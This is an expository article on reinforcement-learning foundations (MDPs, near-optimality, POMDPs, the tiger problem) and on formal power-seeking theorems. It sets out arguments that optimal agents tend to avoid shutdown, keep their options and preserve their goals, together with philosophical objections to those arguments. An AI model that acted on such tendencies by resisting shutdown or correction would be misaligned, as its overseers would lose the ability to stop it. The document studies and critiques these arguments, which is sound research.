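# Partial observability and bounded optimality in real AI agents, and what they mean for power-seeking theorems

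## Rewards, policies and what "optimal" means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, agents learn by trial and error. An agent is a program that acts repeatedly on an environment, such as a game, a warehouse or a computer's file system. After each action it receives a reward, a number that scores how things went. An optimal agent collects as much reward, on average, as any way of behaving could. Real agents fall short of that standard. Most see only part of their environment, which researchers call partial observability, and all run on machines with finite speed and memory. Bounded optimality is a more modest standard for such machines. A program meets it if no other program on the same machine would do better in the same environment.

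The difference matters because arguments that AI agents will resist shutdown or gather resources often start from what an optimal agent would do. If real agents are not optimal, we need to work out which of those arguments still hold.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the formal argument on which most later ones build. They proved that in certain environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open. They acknowledged that their proofs cover only optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable environments, while most real tasks are partially observable and even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal, but they expected the main conclusions to generalise. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) stated these limits more strongly in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, writing that agents cannot observe the whole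 of the real world and that training need not make them "even approximately reward-optimal". An argument about optimal agents might still hold for slightly suboptimal ones, but Turner and Tadepalli allow for agents that are far from optimal.

Philosophers who write about the same arguments use a similar idealisation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, one that scores every possible outcome and always chooses the action with the best probability-weighted score. He calls this assumption substantive, though standard in the AI safety literature, and he doubts the usual defence that optimisation would eliminate any agent that behaved otherwise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that many writers move from "power would help with most goals" to "agents will pursue power" by taking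 for granted that artificial agents have goals and optimise them, which he says may not be obvious.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, build it from four ingredients:

- a set of states, each of them a complete description of the situation;
- a set of actions;
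- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the reward to expect at once from taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Only the probabilities are fixed, so the same action in the same state can lead to very different outcomes. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent in state 65 takes action 2, earns 7 units and lands in state 15. Later it takes action 2 in state 65 again, but earns 5 units and lands in state 44. The agent is also assumed to know exactly which state it is in. This assumption is easy to overlook because the state appears in the notation simply as the input to the agent's choice.

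Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses an MDP small enough to solve by hand. A corridor has a top, middle and bottom cell, with an exit beyond each end. The agent moves up or down one cell at a time. Leaving by the lower exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0, including leaving by the upper exit. The three cells and two exits make five states, and the exits are final states that end the episode.

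A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The corridor has three cells with two actions in each, so it has eight policies that involve no randomness.

To compare policies one needs a measure of how well a run went. The return is the total reward from the present step onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

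$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

An agent that walks straight down from the top cell earns 0, then 0, then 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Discounting favors earlier rewards, though only slightly when $\gamma$ is high. In Murphy's example with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 on step 15 and 0.84 on step 17. Kaelbling and colleagues say that $\gamma$ can be read as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or just a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. If it is the probability of living another step, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ can expect to last about ten steps.

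The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$, written $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the expected return, averaged over chance, of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. As Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) recall in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, every finite discounted MDP has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, without randomness or memory. We therefore never have to choose between a policy that is best from the top cell and another that is best from the bottom.

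### Solving the corridor

The way to find an optimal policy is to work backwards from the rewards. Write $V^*(s)$ for the value of state $s$ under optimal behaviour. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. The unknown value appears on both sides of the equation, so the usual method, value iteration, starts with a guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly.

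Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and guess 0 everywhere. On the first sweep only the bottom cell changes, because only there does a move earn anything: its value becomes 1. On the second sweep the middle cell can look one step ahead to a state worth 1, and its value becomes $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The third sweep gives the top cell $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. A fourth changes nothing, and the calculation is over. The worth of each move then follows:

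| Cell | Worth of moving up | Worth of moving down | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0.81 | down |
| Middle | 0.729 | 0.9 | down |
| Bottom | 0.81 | 1 | down |

An agent that moves up from the middle loses less reward than one might think, because it can turn round, but one that moves up from the top cell loses all of it.

So far, the result of each move has been guaranteed. Suppose instead that the floor is slippery, so that a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The bottom cell's value now satisfies $V^* = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V^*$, which gives about 0.98, and the middle and top cells come to about 0.86 and 0.75. The values are lower than before, but the optimal policy is the same.

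If the designer moves the reward to the upper exit, the optimal policy changes completely, and every arrow points up. Behaviour is optimal only for a given reward function, so a claim about what "most" optimal agents do has to be a claim about most reward functions.

The discount factor also affects which policies are optimal. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, so any policy that steps down from the bottom cell is optimal, whatever it does elsewhere. With $\gamma = 1$, delay does not reduce a reward's value. Murphy writes that every move is then worth 1. This overlooks one exception, since stepping up out of the top cell still ends the episode with no reward, but he is right that the values no longer guide the agent. From the middle cell, up and down are equally good. An agent that always went up from the middle cell and down from the top cell would move back and forth between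 them forever and earn nothing, even though each of its moves has the highest possible value.

What counts as optimal also depends on how an agent combines future rewards. It might maximise its total reward over a fixed number of steps, its discounted return, or its long-run average reward per step. Kaelbling and colleagues built an environment with three routes out of the starting state, where a different route is best under each criterion. Over five steps the routes earn 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. With $\gamma = 0.9$ their discounted returns are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly best. The third has the highest long-run average, at 11 per step. The choice of criterion matters for questions about shutdown because the result that Turner and colleagues apply most directly to shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward.

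Value iteration needs an entry for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment. An environment made of 100 on-off switches has $2^{100}$ states, about $10^{30}$. Murphy calls this problem the curse of dimensionality, the standard term, and gives the standard response, which is to approximate.

### Near-optimal policies

A policy is near-optimal if its expected return falls short of the best possible by at most a stated amount, $\varepsilon$. Chi and colleagues write the condition as

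$$V^{\pi}(s) \ge V^*(s) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

In the corridor with a dry floor and $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that moves down with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.1 has values of about 0.69, 0.85 and 0.98 from top to bottom. The optimal values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The largest shortfall is just under 0.12, in the top cell, where a step up ends the episode. The policy is therefore near-optimal for $\varepsilon = 0.12$ but not for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

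Whether a given $\varepsilon$ is large depends on the range of possible returns. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 is therefore a tenth of the range in the first case and a hundredth in the second.

Because the definition requires the bound to hold "for every state", a policy's $\varepsilon$ depends on its worst state. A policy that moves down from the middle and bottom cells but up from the top one is optimal from the first two and earns nothing from the top, so its $\varepsilon$ is 0.81. Researchers also score policies by their average value over the states in which episodes start. If every episode starts in the middle cell, this policy gets the highest possible score. The agent never visits the top cell, so nobody could tell the policy from an optimal one by looking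 only at its rewards.

Practitioners settle for near-optimality for good reason. Many learning algorithms provably reach optimal behaviour eventually, but Kaelbling and colleagues call this guarantee "reassuring, but useless in practical terms". An agent that quickly levels off at 99% of the optimum may well be preferable to one that is guaranteed to reach the optimum but learns slowly. Even with a known model, it is worth stopping value iteration early, and the resulting loss is bounded. If a sweep changes every value by less than $\delta$, the policy that takes the best-looking action in each state falls short of optimal by at most $2\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is $18\delta$ for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $198\delta$ for $\gamma = 0.99$, so the further ahead an agent looks, the more loss a small error in its values can cause.

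### From the corridor to real agents

The corridor was easy to solve because the solver knows which cell the agent is in, can list every state and knows the rules in advance, but real agents have none of these advantages.

- **The agent does not see everything.** A robot in front of a door may be at any of several doors that look alike, each calling for a different move.
- **It cannot compute everything.** Even with a perfect description of its environment, it may have no feasible way to work out the best policy.
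- **It learns from limited experience.** Nobody hands it the transition probabilities and rewards, so it must estimate what its actions do from a finite number of trials.

These gaps affect systems built on large language models as well as robots. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MDP applies to such systems. When developers tune a chatbot on human preferences, the MDP has a single step, in which the prompt is the only state, the whole response is the action, and a score is the reward. An agent that searches the web or runs code acts over many steps. Its actions include calls to outside tools as well as text, and its reward may arrive only when the task is done. It also works from observations, such as search results and user messages, that reveal only part of the state of the world, so the paper models the tasks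 of such agents as partially observable.

An agent may also come to pursue something other than its reward. All the definitions above treat the reward function as the agent's goal, but many training methods use reward as a signal for adjusting the numbers inside a neural network. Turner and Tadepalli caution that a network trained this way may not optimise reward in situations unlike those it trained on. For example, an agent trained in the corridor with the reward always at the lower end could learn to always move down, which would be optimal in every cell. If someone then moved the reward to the upper exit without retraining the agent, it would still walk out at the bottom.

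## What the power-seeking theorems prove about optimal agents

Suppose for now that an agent's reward function is its goal and that the agent pursues this goal optimally. Turner and colleagues asked what such an agent would tend to do if we knew its environment but not its reward function. They illustrated their answer with an environment of eight states.

The agent begins at a start state, where it can switch off, go left or go right. It can never return to the start. *Off* is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Left and right each lead through an entrance to a room with two states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state, R1 or R2, or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that an agent in L2 must go back to L1 on the next step. Taking the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent collects a state's reward on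 every step it spends there.

### Options as patterns of visits

Turner and colleagues describe each of the agent's options by how often it would visit each state, discounting later visits just as one discounts later rewards. An agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ has the visit distribution

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}],$$

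where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent in Off makes 10 discounted visits to Off, because $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. An agent in R1 has more choice. It can stay, for 10 visits to R1, or move to R2 and stay there, for 1 visit to R1 and 9 to R2. It can also alternate, for about 5.3 visits to R1 and 4.7 to R2.

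A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of each state's reward times the policy's visits to that state. The visits depend only on the environment and the policy, so we can study what an agent can do before we know its reward function.

$\mathcal{F}(s)$ is the set of visit distributions available from $s$. Off has one, L1 has two and R1 has three. One of R1's three, alternating between R1 and R2, is never uniquely best, because the agent does better by staying at R1 if R1 has the higher reward and by moving to R2 for good if R2 does. Some of the theorems ignore distributions that are never uniquely best.

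### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. They therefore average the optimal value of a state over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the reward for its current state. The factor in front converts the discounted total into an average reward per future step. Without it, the measure would usually grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

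If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, POWER is 1/2 at Off and 2/3 at R1. From Off, the agent receives the same reward at every future step, and that reward is 1/2 on average. From R1, the agent can spend every future step in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, and the larger of two uniform draws is 2/3 on average.

L1 takes slightly more work. If L1 pays more than L2, the agent stays. If L2 pays more, the agent alternates and collects the higher reward on every other step. The same expression covers both cases:

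$$V^* - R(L_1) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\Big[\max(r_{L1}, r_{L2}) + \gamma\, r_{L1}\Big].$$

Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ and putting in the averages, 2/3 for the maximum and 1/2 for $r_{L1}$, gives the middle row of the table.

| State | POWER | With $\gamma = 0.1$ | With $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$ | 0.65 | 0.59 |
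| R1 | $2/3$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A short-sighted agent loses little by being in L1, because it can still reach the better of two rewards on the next step. A patient agent loses more because it cannot stay in L2.

However, this ranking depends on the distribution. If we were certain that only Off gave any reward, Off would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that would hold whatever we believed about the agent's rewards.

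### What "most reward functions" means

The power-seeking theorems rely on permuting rewards. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions made by reassigning its rewards among the states. With eight states, the orbit has 40,320 members if every state has a different reward, but only eight if one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. A distribution over reward functions has an orbit defined the same way.

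Turner and colleagues say an inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy the reverse, ignoring ties. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an even split passes. But it is also demanding, because the inequality fails the test if more members satisfy the reverse in even one orbit.

In the orbit of eight, for instance, each member puts the single reward in a different state. For $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, one member makes it optimal to switch off, three make it optimal to go left and three make it optimal to go right. The eighth puts the reward at the start, where the agent can never return, so every choice is equally good. Going right is therefore uniquely optimal for three times as many members as switching off, and for the same number as going left.

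Swapping the two rooms proves, without checking each orbit separately, that at least as many reward functions in every orbit make going right better as make going left better. The swap exchanges the rewards of the two entrances, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2. Because the agent can do anything in the right-hand room that it could do in the left-hand one, the swap turns any reward function that makes left better into one that makes right better. No two reward functions turn into the same one, so each member of an orbit that makes left better has its own partner in that orbit that makes right better.

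The argument does not work in reverse. Suppose the reward is 1 at R2, 0.8 at L2 and 0 in the other states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going right is optimal. Going right is still optimal after swapping the rewards of R2 and L2, because the agent can get 0.8 on every step at R2 but can get 1 at L2 only on every other step.

$\mathcal{F}(s)$ contains a copy of $\mathcal{F}(s')$ if swapping pairs of states turns every option at $s'$ into an option at $s$. Turner and colleagues prove that $s$ then has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most distributions over reward functions, at every discount factor. If two actions lead into separate regions and the first region's options contain a copy of the second's, the first action tends to be optimal.

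The same kind of swap can turn a goal of shutting down into a goal of surviving. In an example from Thorstad, Off pays 3, both left-hand states pay 2, both right-hand states pay 1, and the start and entrances pay nothing. Exchange the rewards of Off and R2, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the best returns from the start change as follows:

| | Off pays | R2 pays | Switch off | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
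| Before the swap | 3 | 1 | **27** | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| After the swap | 1 | 3 | 9 | 16.2 | **24.3** |

### Why agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown

Turner and colleagues admit that few environments have the exact symmetries needed for results that hold at every discount factor. Their more widely applicable results concern agents that maximise average reward per step. Only the pattern such an agent eventually settles into affects this average, and that pattern can be described by the share of time the agent spends in each state. The patterns worth considering from the start state are staying in Off, L1, R1 or R2 for ever, and alternating between L1 and L2.

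The main theorem compares two sets of such patterns. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and the patterns in these sets share no states with the remaining patterns, then agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in the larger set. These agents therefore tend not to settle in any given state if they could settle in others.

In our example, the agent can stay in four states, Off, L1, R1 and R2. If all the rewards differ, each of these states has the highest reward in exactly a quarter of the orbit. Switching off can be optimal only when Off has the highest reward, so it is optimal in at most a quarter of the orbit. If the agent could stay in 999 states besides Off, the limit would be one in a thousand.

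The argument so far applies to other states as well as shutdown. A robot that maximises average reward also tends not to settle at the centre of a room, though it may well drive across it. Shutdown differs because an agent that enters Off cannot leave, so it must avoid Off entirely if it is to settle anywhere else. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck with a single final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. So for most reward functions it is better not to die immediately, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's own score.

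Optimal agents do not always move towards POWER. Turner and colleagues built an environment in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, however, north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3. This can happen because POWER averages how much reward an agent could get, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on how often it leads to the most reward.

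A one-way chain of five states shows the same thing. The agent can stop at any state or move on to the next, but it can never go back, and the last state is Off. For a very patient agent with uniform rewards, POWER is 5/6 at the first state, 4/5 at the second and 1/2 at the last. But the first state is the best of the five in only a fifth of an orbit with distinct rewards. In the other four fifths, it is optimal to move on to a state with less POWER. The theorem about destinations still holds, because the agent stops before Off in four fifths of the orbit. The two tendencies agree when each action leads to destinations that the other can no longer reach.

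### What the proofs assume

The proofs rest on the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The agent sees the full state.
- The agent follows an optimal policy for its reward function. For the shutdown result, it maximises average reward.
- The environment has the required symmetry, so that one set of options contains an exact copy of another.
- Every permutation in an orbit counts equally.

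Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalise but did not prove it. They also conjectured, without proof, that agents with $\gamma$ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from other agents, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

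Turner and colleagues argue that the theorems' symmetry assumption holds in many environments, because the environments that researchers use tend to be regular. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, whatever it can do in one room it can also do in the others. They warn that irregular randomness makes exact symmetries hard to find.

Even a little randomness can make the result about single states inapplicable, because that result compares states in which the agent can be certain to end up. If one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random on every step and the final screen records where it was, no policy can guarantee any particular final screen. Staying alive might still be optimal for most reward functions, since the symmetry is a sufficient condition and not a necessary one, but the proof no longer shows this. Turner and colleagues left for future work the case where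 sets of options are only "almost similar".

Even where the symmetry holds, the theorems may support a weaker conclusion than one expects. They suggest that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, since that would reduce its options. But each arrangement of the room with the vase intact has a counterpart with the vase broken. If the robot can settle in any of them, then for half of the reward functions in an orbit with distinct rewards, the best arrangement has a broken vase. In those cases, the robot keeps its options open at first and breaks the vase later.

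### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

The theorems often appear in arguments that AI could permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that such arguments need a stronger premise, which he calls *catastrophic goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain aims so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered. Turner and colleagues prove only that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad calls this gap premise shifting. Shutdown avoidance helps explain why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try to do so.

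Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An agent could likewise seek POWER to benefit humanity or save the whales. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a nation-state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

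This objection seems right about what the theorems leave out, and Turner and colleagues did label the step to resource accumulation a conjecture. But avoiding shutdown matters even without a catastrophe. If developers plan to switch off a misbehaving system, they have reason to care whether it tends to prevent this, whatever its goals.

Getting from shutdown to disempowerment also requires showing that one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. Tarsney gives a counterexample in which friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that they would all go along with any topping one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Tarsney thinks power is at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, but he leaves the exact conditions to later work.

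### What counts as an option

Thorstad's second objection is to how the theorems count reward functions. Suppose we replace Off with a large network of states called Dreamland. Inside it, the agent can move from any state to any other, but it can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the left-hand and right-hand rooms. The same theorems then imply that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. With 30 Dreamland states, an agent that maximised average reward would enter Dreamland for about nine tenths of the reward functions in an orbit with distinct rewards.

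Thorstad sees two possible responses. One is to accept the result, but then developers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. The other is to say that an intelligent agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same and value them alike. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do, and it no longer matters much that shutdown is a single state.

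The best way to defend the theorems is to take the second option and count two states separately only if the agent's goal could distinguish between them. If an agent's goals concern things outside the computer, such as deliveries or sales, then every Dreamland state leads to the same outcome, just as Off does, while an active agent can still bring about many different outcomes. The argument for avoiding shutdown still holds, but it now depends on a claim about the kinds of goals that agents have, and counting states cannot establish that claim.

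In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow raises a related doubt about how to divide up outcomes. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose goals we do not know. He says that models like that of Turner and colleagues allow different actions to lead to the same outcome, as if Sia could not care how she got there. In the real world she might care. If she most wants to calculate the digits of $\pi$, she may not want to interrupt her work to take over the world, even if she could resume it afterwards. Gallow therefore treats the outcomes of different actions as different worlds and lets Sia have separate desires about each.

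Gallow's own model has a similar weakness. He assumes that learning how much Sia likes some worlds is no evidence about how much she likes others. But an agent with almost any recognisable goal values similar worlds similarly. Someone who wants to save the whales, for example, values two whale-filled worlds about equally if they differ only by a grain of sand. Without some way to group similar worlds, Gallow's probabilities also depend on how finely one divides them.

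### From counts to probabilities

Even with the states divided up correctly, it is unclear how the permutations bear on any actual agent. Thorstad calls them motivationally inert, because an agent acts on its own values and not on rearranged versions of them. To draw a conclusion about behaviour, we would need to add the premise that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the rearranged versions.

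Thorstad doubts that counting the permutations of an agent's values that favour power-seeking shows how likely the agent is to seek power. Suppose he could either help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, far more permutations would favour a crime, yet he would be hardly any more likely to commit one. He expects the same of a superintelligent agent that can learn values, even imperfectly, from imperfect training.

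In the earlier orbit of eight, only one member makes shutdown optimal. Suppose developers are 93% likely to produce that member and 1% likely to produce each of the others. The agent then has a 93% chance of switching itself off, even though the theorem is still true.

Turner and colleagues mention in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others, and they accept that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, develops this objection under the name "designer neutrality". We want to know what will happen given the choices that designers make, so a result that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment.

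Turner and colleagues reply that the harmless members of an orbit may be hard to specify. Tarsney uses permutations to express ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, he argues, we have no reason to expect it to value one outcome more than another, so we should treat every permutation as equally likely. He adds that intelligence does not guarantee any particular goal, and that developers may find it hard to be confident before deployment that they have trained away a default tendency. He writes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

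Another reply is based on description length. Even if training favours simple goals and the safe ones are simple, adding an instruction to a short program for a safe reward function can swap two of its rewards. If the instruction takes ten bits, and each extra bit halves a program's probability, the swapped version is still about a thousandth as likely as the original. We therefore can't treat the swapped version as impossible, but a thousandth is far less than a half.

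On balance, Thorstad's objection shows that "most reward functions" can't be read as "most agents that people will build". Tarsney's defence works only to the extent that we are ignorant of agents' goals, and designers know something about the goals they train for. How far their influence extends depends on training, which the theorems do not model.

### Predicting agents whose goals are unknown

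Gallow finds that we can predict surprisingly little about Sia's choices if we know nothing about her desires. If her desires are random and she has only two options, each is equally likely to be the better one, even if one of them would gain her resources or protect her life. If she has three options and no two can lead to the same world, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given one. With four such options, the minimum is 12.5%.

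He does find three biases. One is that Sia tends to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action that could lead to many worlds has an expected utility averaged over all of them, which is usually middling. An action with a sure result can be very good or very bad, so it is more often the best option available. This result assumes that Sia's desires are normally distributed. The bias need not favour power. For example, Sia cannot foresee what she would choose after improving her own intelligence, so doing so may leave more to chance.

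Sia also tends to choose actions that leave her more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait and choose from four others. If she values the five prizes independently and at random, today's is her favourite with probability 1/5, so she waits with probability 4/5. But the option that leaves her more choices may not be the safest. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. If her desires are random and she settles on a plan in advance, she is much more likely to begin with roulette, because only one plan takes the safe option at once and many start with roulette.

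The remaining bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and later choose between two prizes, or change them so that she is certain to choose the first. If her desires about the three possible results are independent and identically distributed, keeping her present desires is better two thirds of the time, because two of the three results follow from keeping them. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue against the more general claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

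Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the fear that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

Tarsney gets further by asking what power would have to be for agents with random goals to want it. He models a choice as a step into a decision tree, a branching set of later choices and chance events that ends in some final outcome. Each tree gives the agent a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, from which it can choose. His random agent maximises expected utility. We know nothing about its utility function except that it does not value every outcome equally, that no pattern of values is ruled out, and that every permutation is equally likely. He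 then compares four meanings of "more power":

| Tree A gives more power than tree B if ... | A random agent that can enter either ... |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery in B and others besides | is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's set of lotteries in every direction | chooses A with probability 1 |
| after relabelling outcomes, A offers every lottery in B and others besides | is at least as likely to choose A as B |
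| after relabelling outcomes, A extends B's set in every direction | is more likely to choose A |

Survival is an example of the first kind of power, and usually of the second. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available. If a surviving agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, its options include that lottery and others. When A extends B in every direction, the agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for the chance to reach A.

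Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and these definitions cannot rank all of them. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what random agents will do. Suppose an agent must choose between two trees with the same ten possible outcomes. The first tree lets it rule out one outcome and gives the other nine equal chances. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with anything but one particular outcome prefers the first tree because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second because its chance of success is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Predicting which tree an agent will enter therefore requires knowing how many of the outcomes would satisfy it.

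The trade-offs matter less for an agent that could gain almost complete control over events. It could then achieve nearly any goal, so most expected-utility maximisers would be tempted to seek that control, unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. Tarsney therefore thinks that the idea of convergence on power is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a real chance of near-absolute power. It may be of little use for predicting how agents behave in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power can mean giving up a quiet life.

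## Partial observability and the cost of planning under it

The power-seeking theorems assume an agent that always knows which state it is in. Few real agents do, and the standard model of their situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment moves between states exactly as in an MDP, but after each action the agent receives only an observation, which may fit several states. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, add two ingredients to the MDP:

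- a set of observations that the agent might receive;
- an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the chance of receiving observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

The agent still tries to maximise its expected discounted return. If every observation identifies the state, the POMDP is just an MDP. At the opposite extreme, every state produces the same observation, so the agent learns nothing about the state from what it observes.

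Kaelbling and colleagues consider a robot in an office building with many similar corridors. The robot might be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it kept only its best guess, say the fourth floor, it would have no reason to look for a floor number. They therefore give the agent a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state given all the agent's past actions and observations.

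POMDPs do not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most actions do both. A robot that crashes at a dead end loses time, but the crash also tells it where it is.

### Updating a belief

Suppose the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$. Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

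The sum is the probability that the action took the agent to $s'$, before the agent uses the new observation. Multiplying by $O(s',a,o)$ gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with four cells in a row. The third cell is the goal, which the agent recognises when it is there, and the other three look alike. When the agent tries to move east or west, it goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise. If it moves into a wall, it stays put. At first the agent believes it is equally likely to be in the first, second or fourth cell.

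The agent moves east. Before it looks, the probabilities of the four cells are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It does not see the goal, so it rules out the third cell and rescales the rest to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east, still having seen only blank cells, it is 74% sure that it is in the fourth cell.

A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state, so the agent can discard the history. But computing it correctly requires the true transition and observation probabilities, which a real agent may have to learn.

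### The tiger problem

The best-known POMDP has two states. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

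With no information, opening a door is worth $(10-100)/2 = -45$ on average. Suppose the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. It is now 85% sure that the prize is on the right, and opening the right-hand door is worth

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5.$$

That is still worse than paying 1 to listen again. If the next sound also comes from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to

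$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97,$$

and opening the right-hand door is worth about $+6.7$. If the next sound comes from the right instead, the two signals cancel and the agent is back at 50%. Its belief therefore depends only on how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

| Lead of "left" over "right" | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Worth of opening the right-hand door |
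|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Kaelbling and colleagues computed that an agent playing indefinitely with discounting does best to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than the other, then open the door on the other side. *Convex Is Back* (2025) expresses the same kind of policy as a threshold, with the agent listening until its belief that the tiger is on one of the sides falls low enough.

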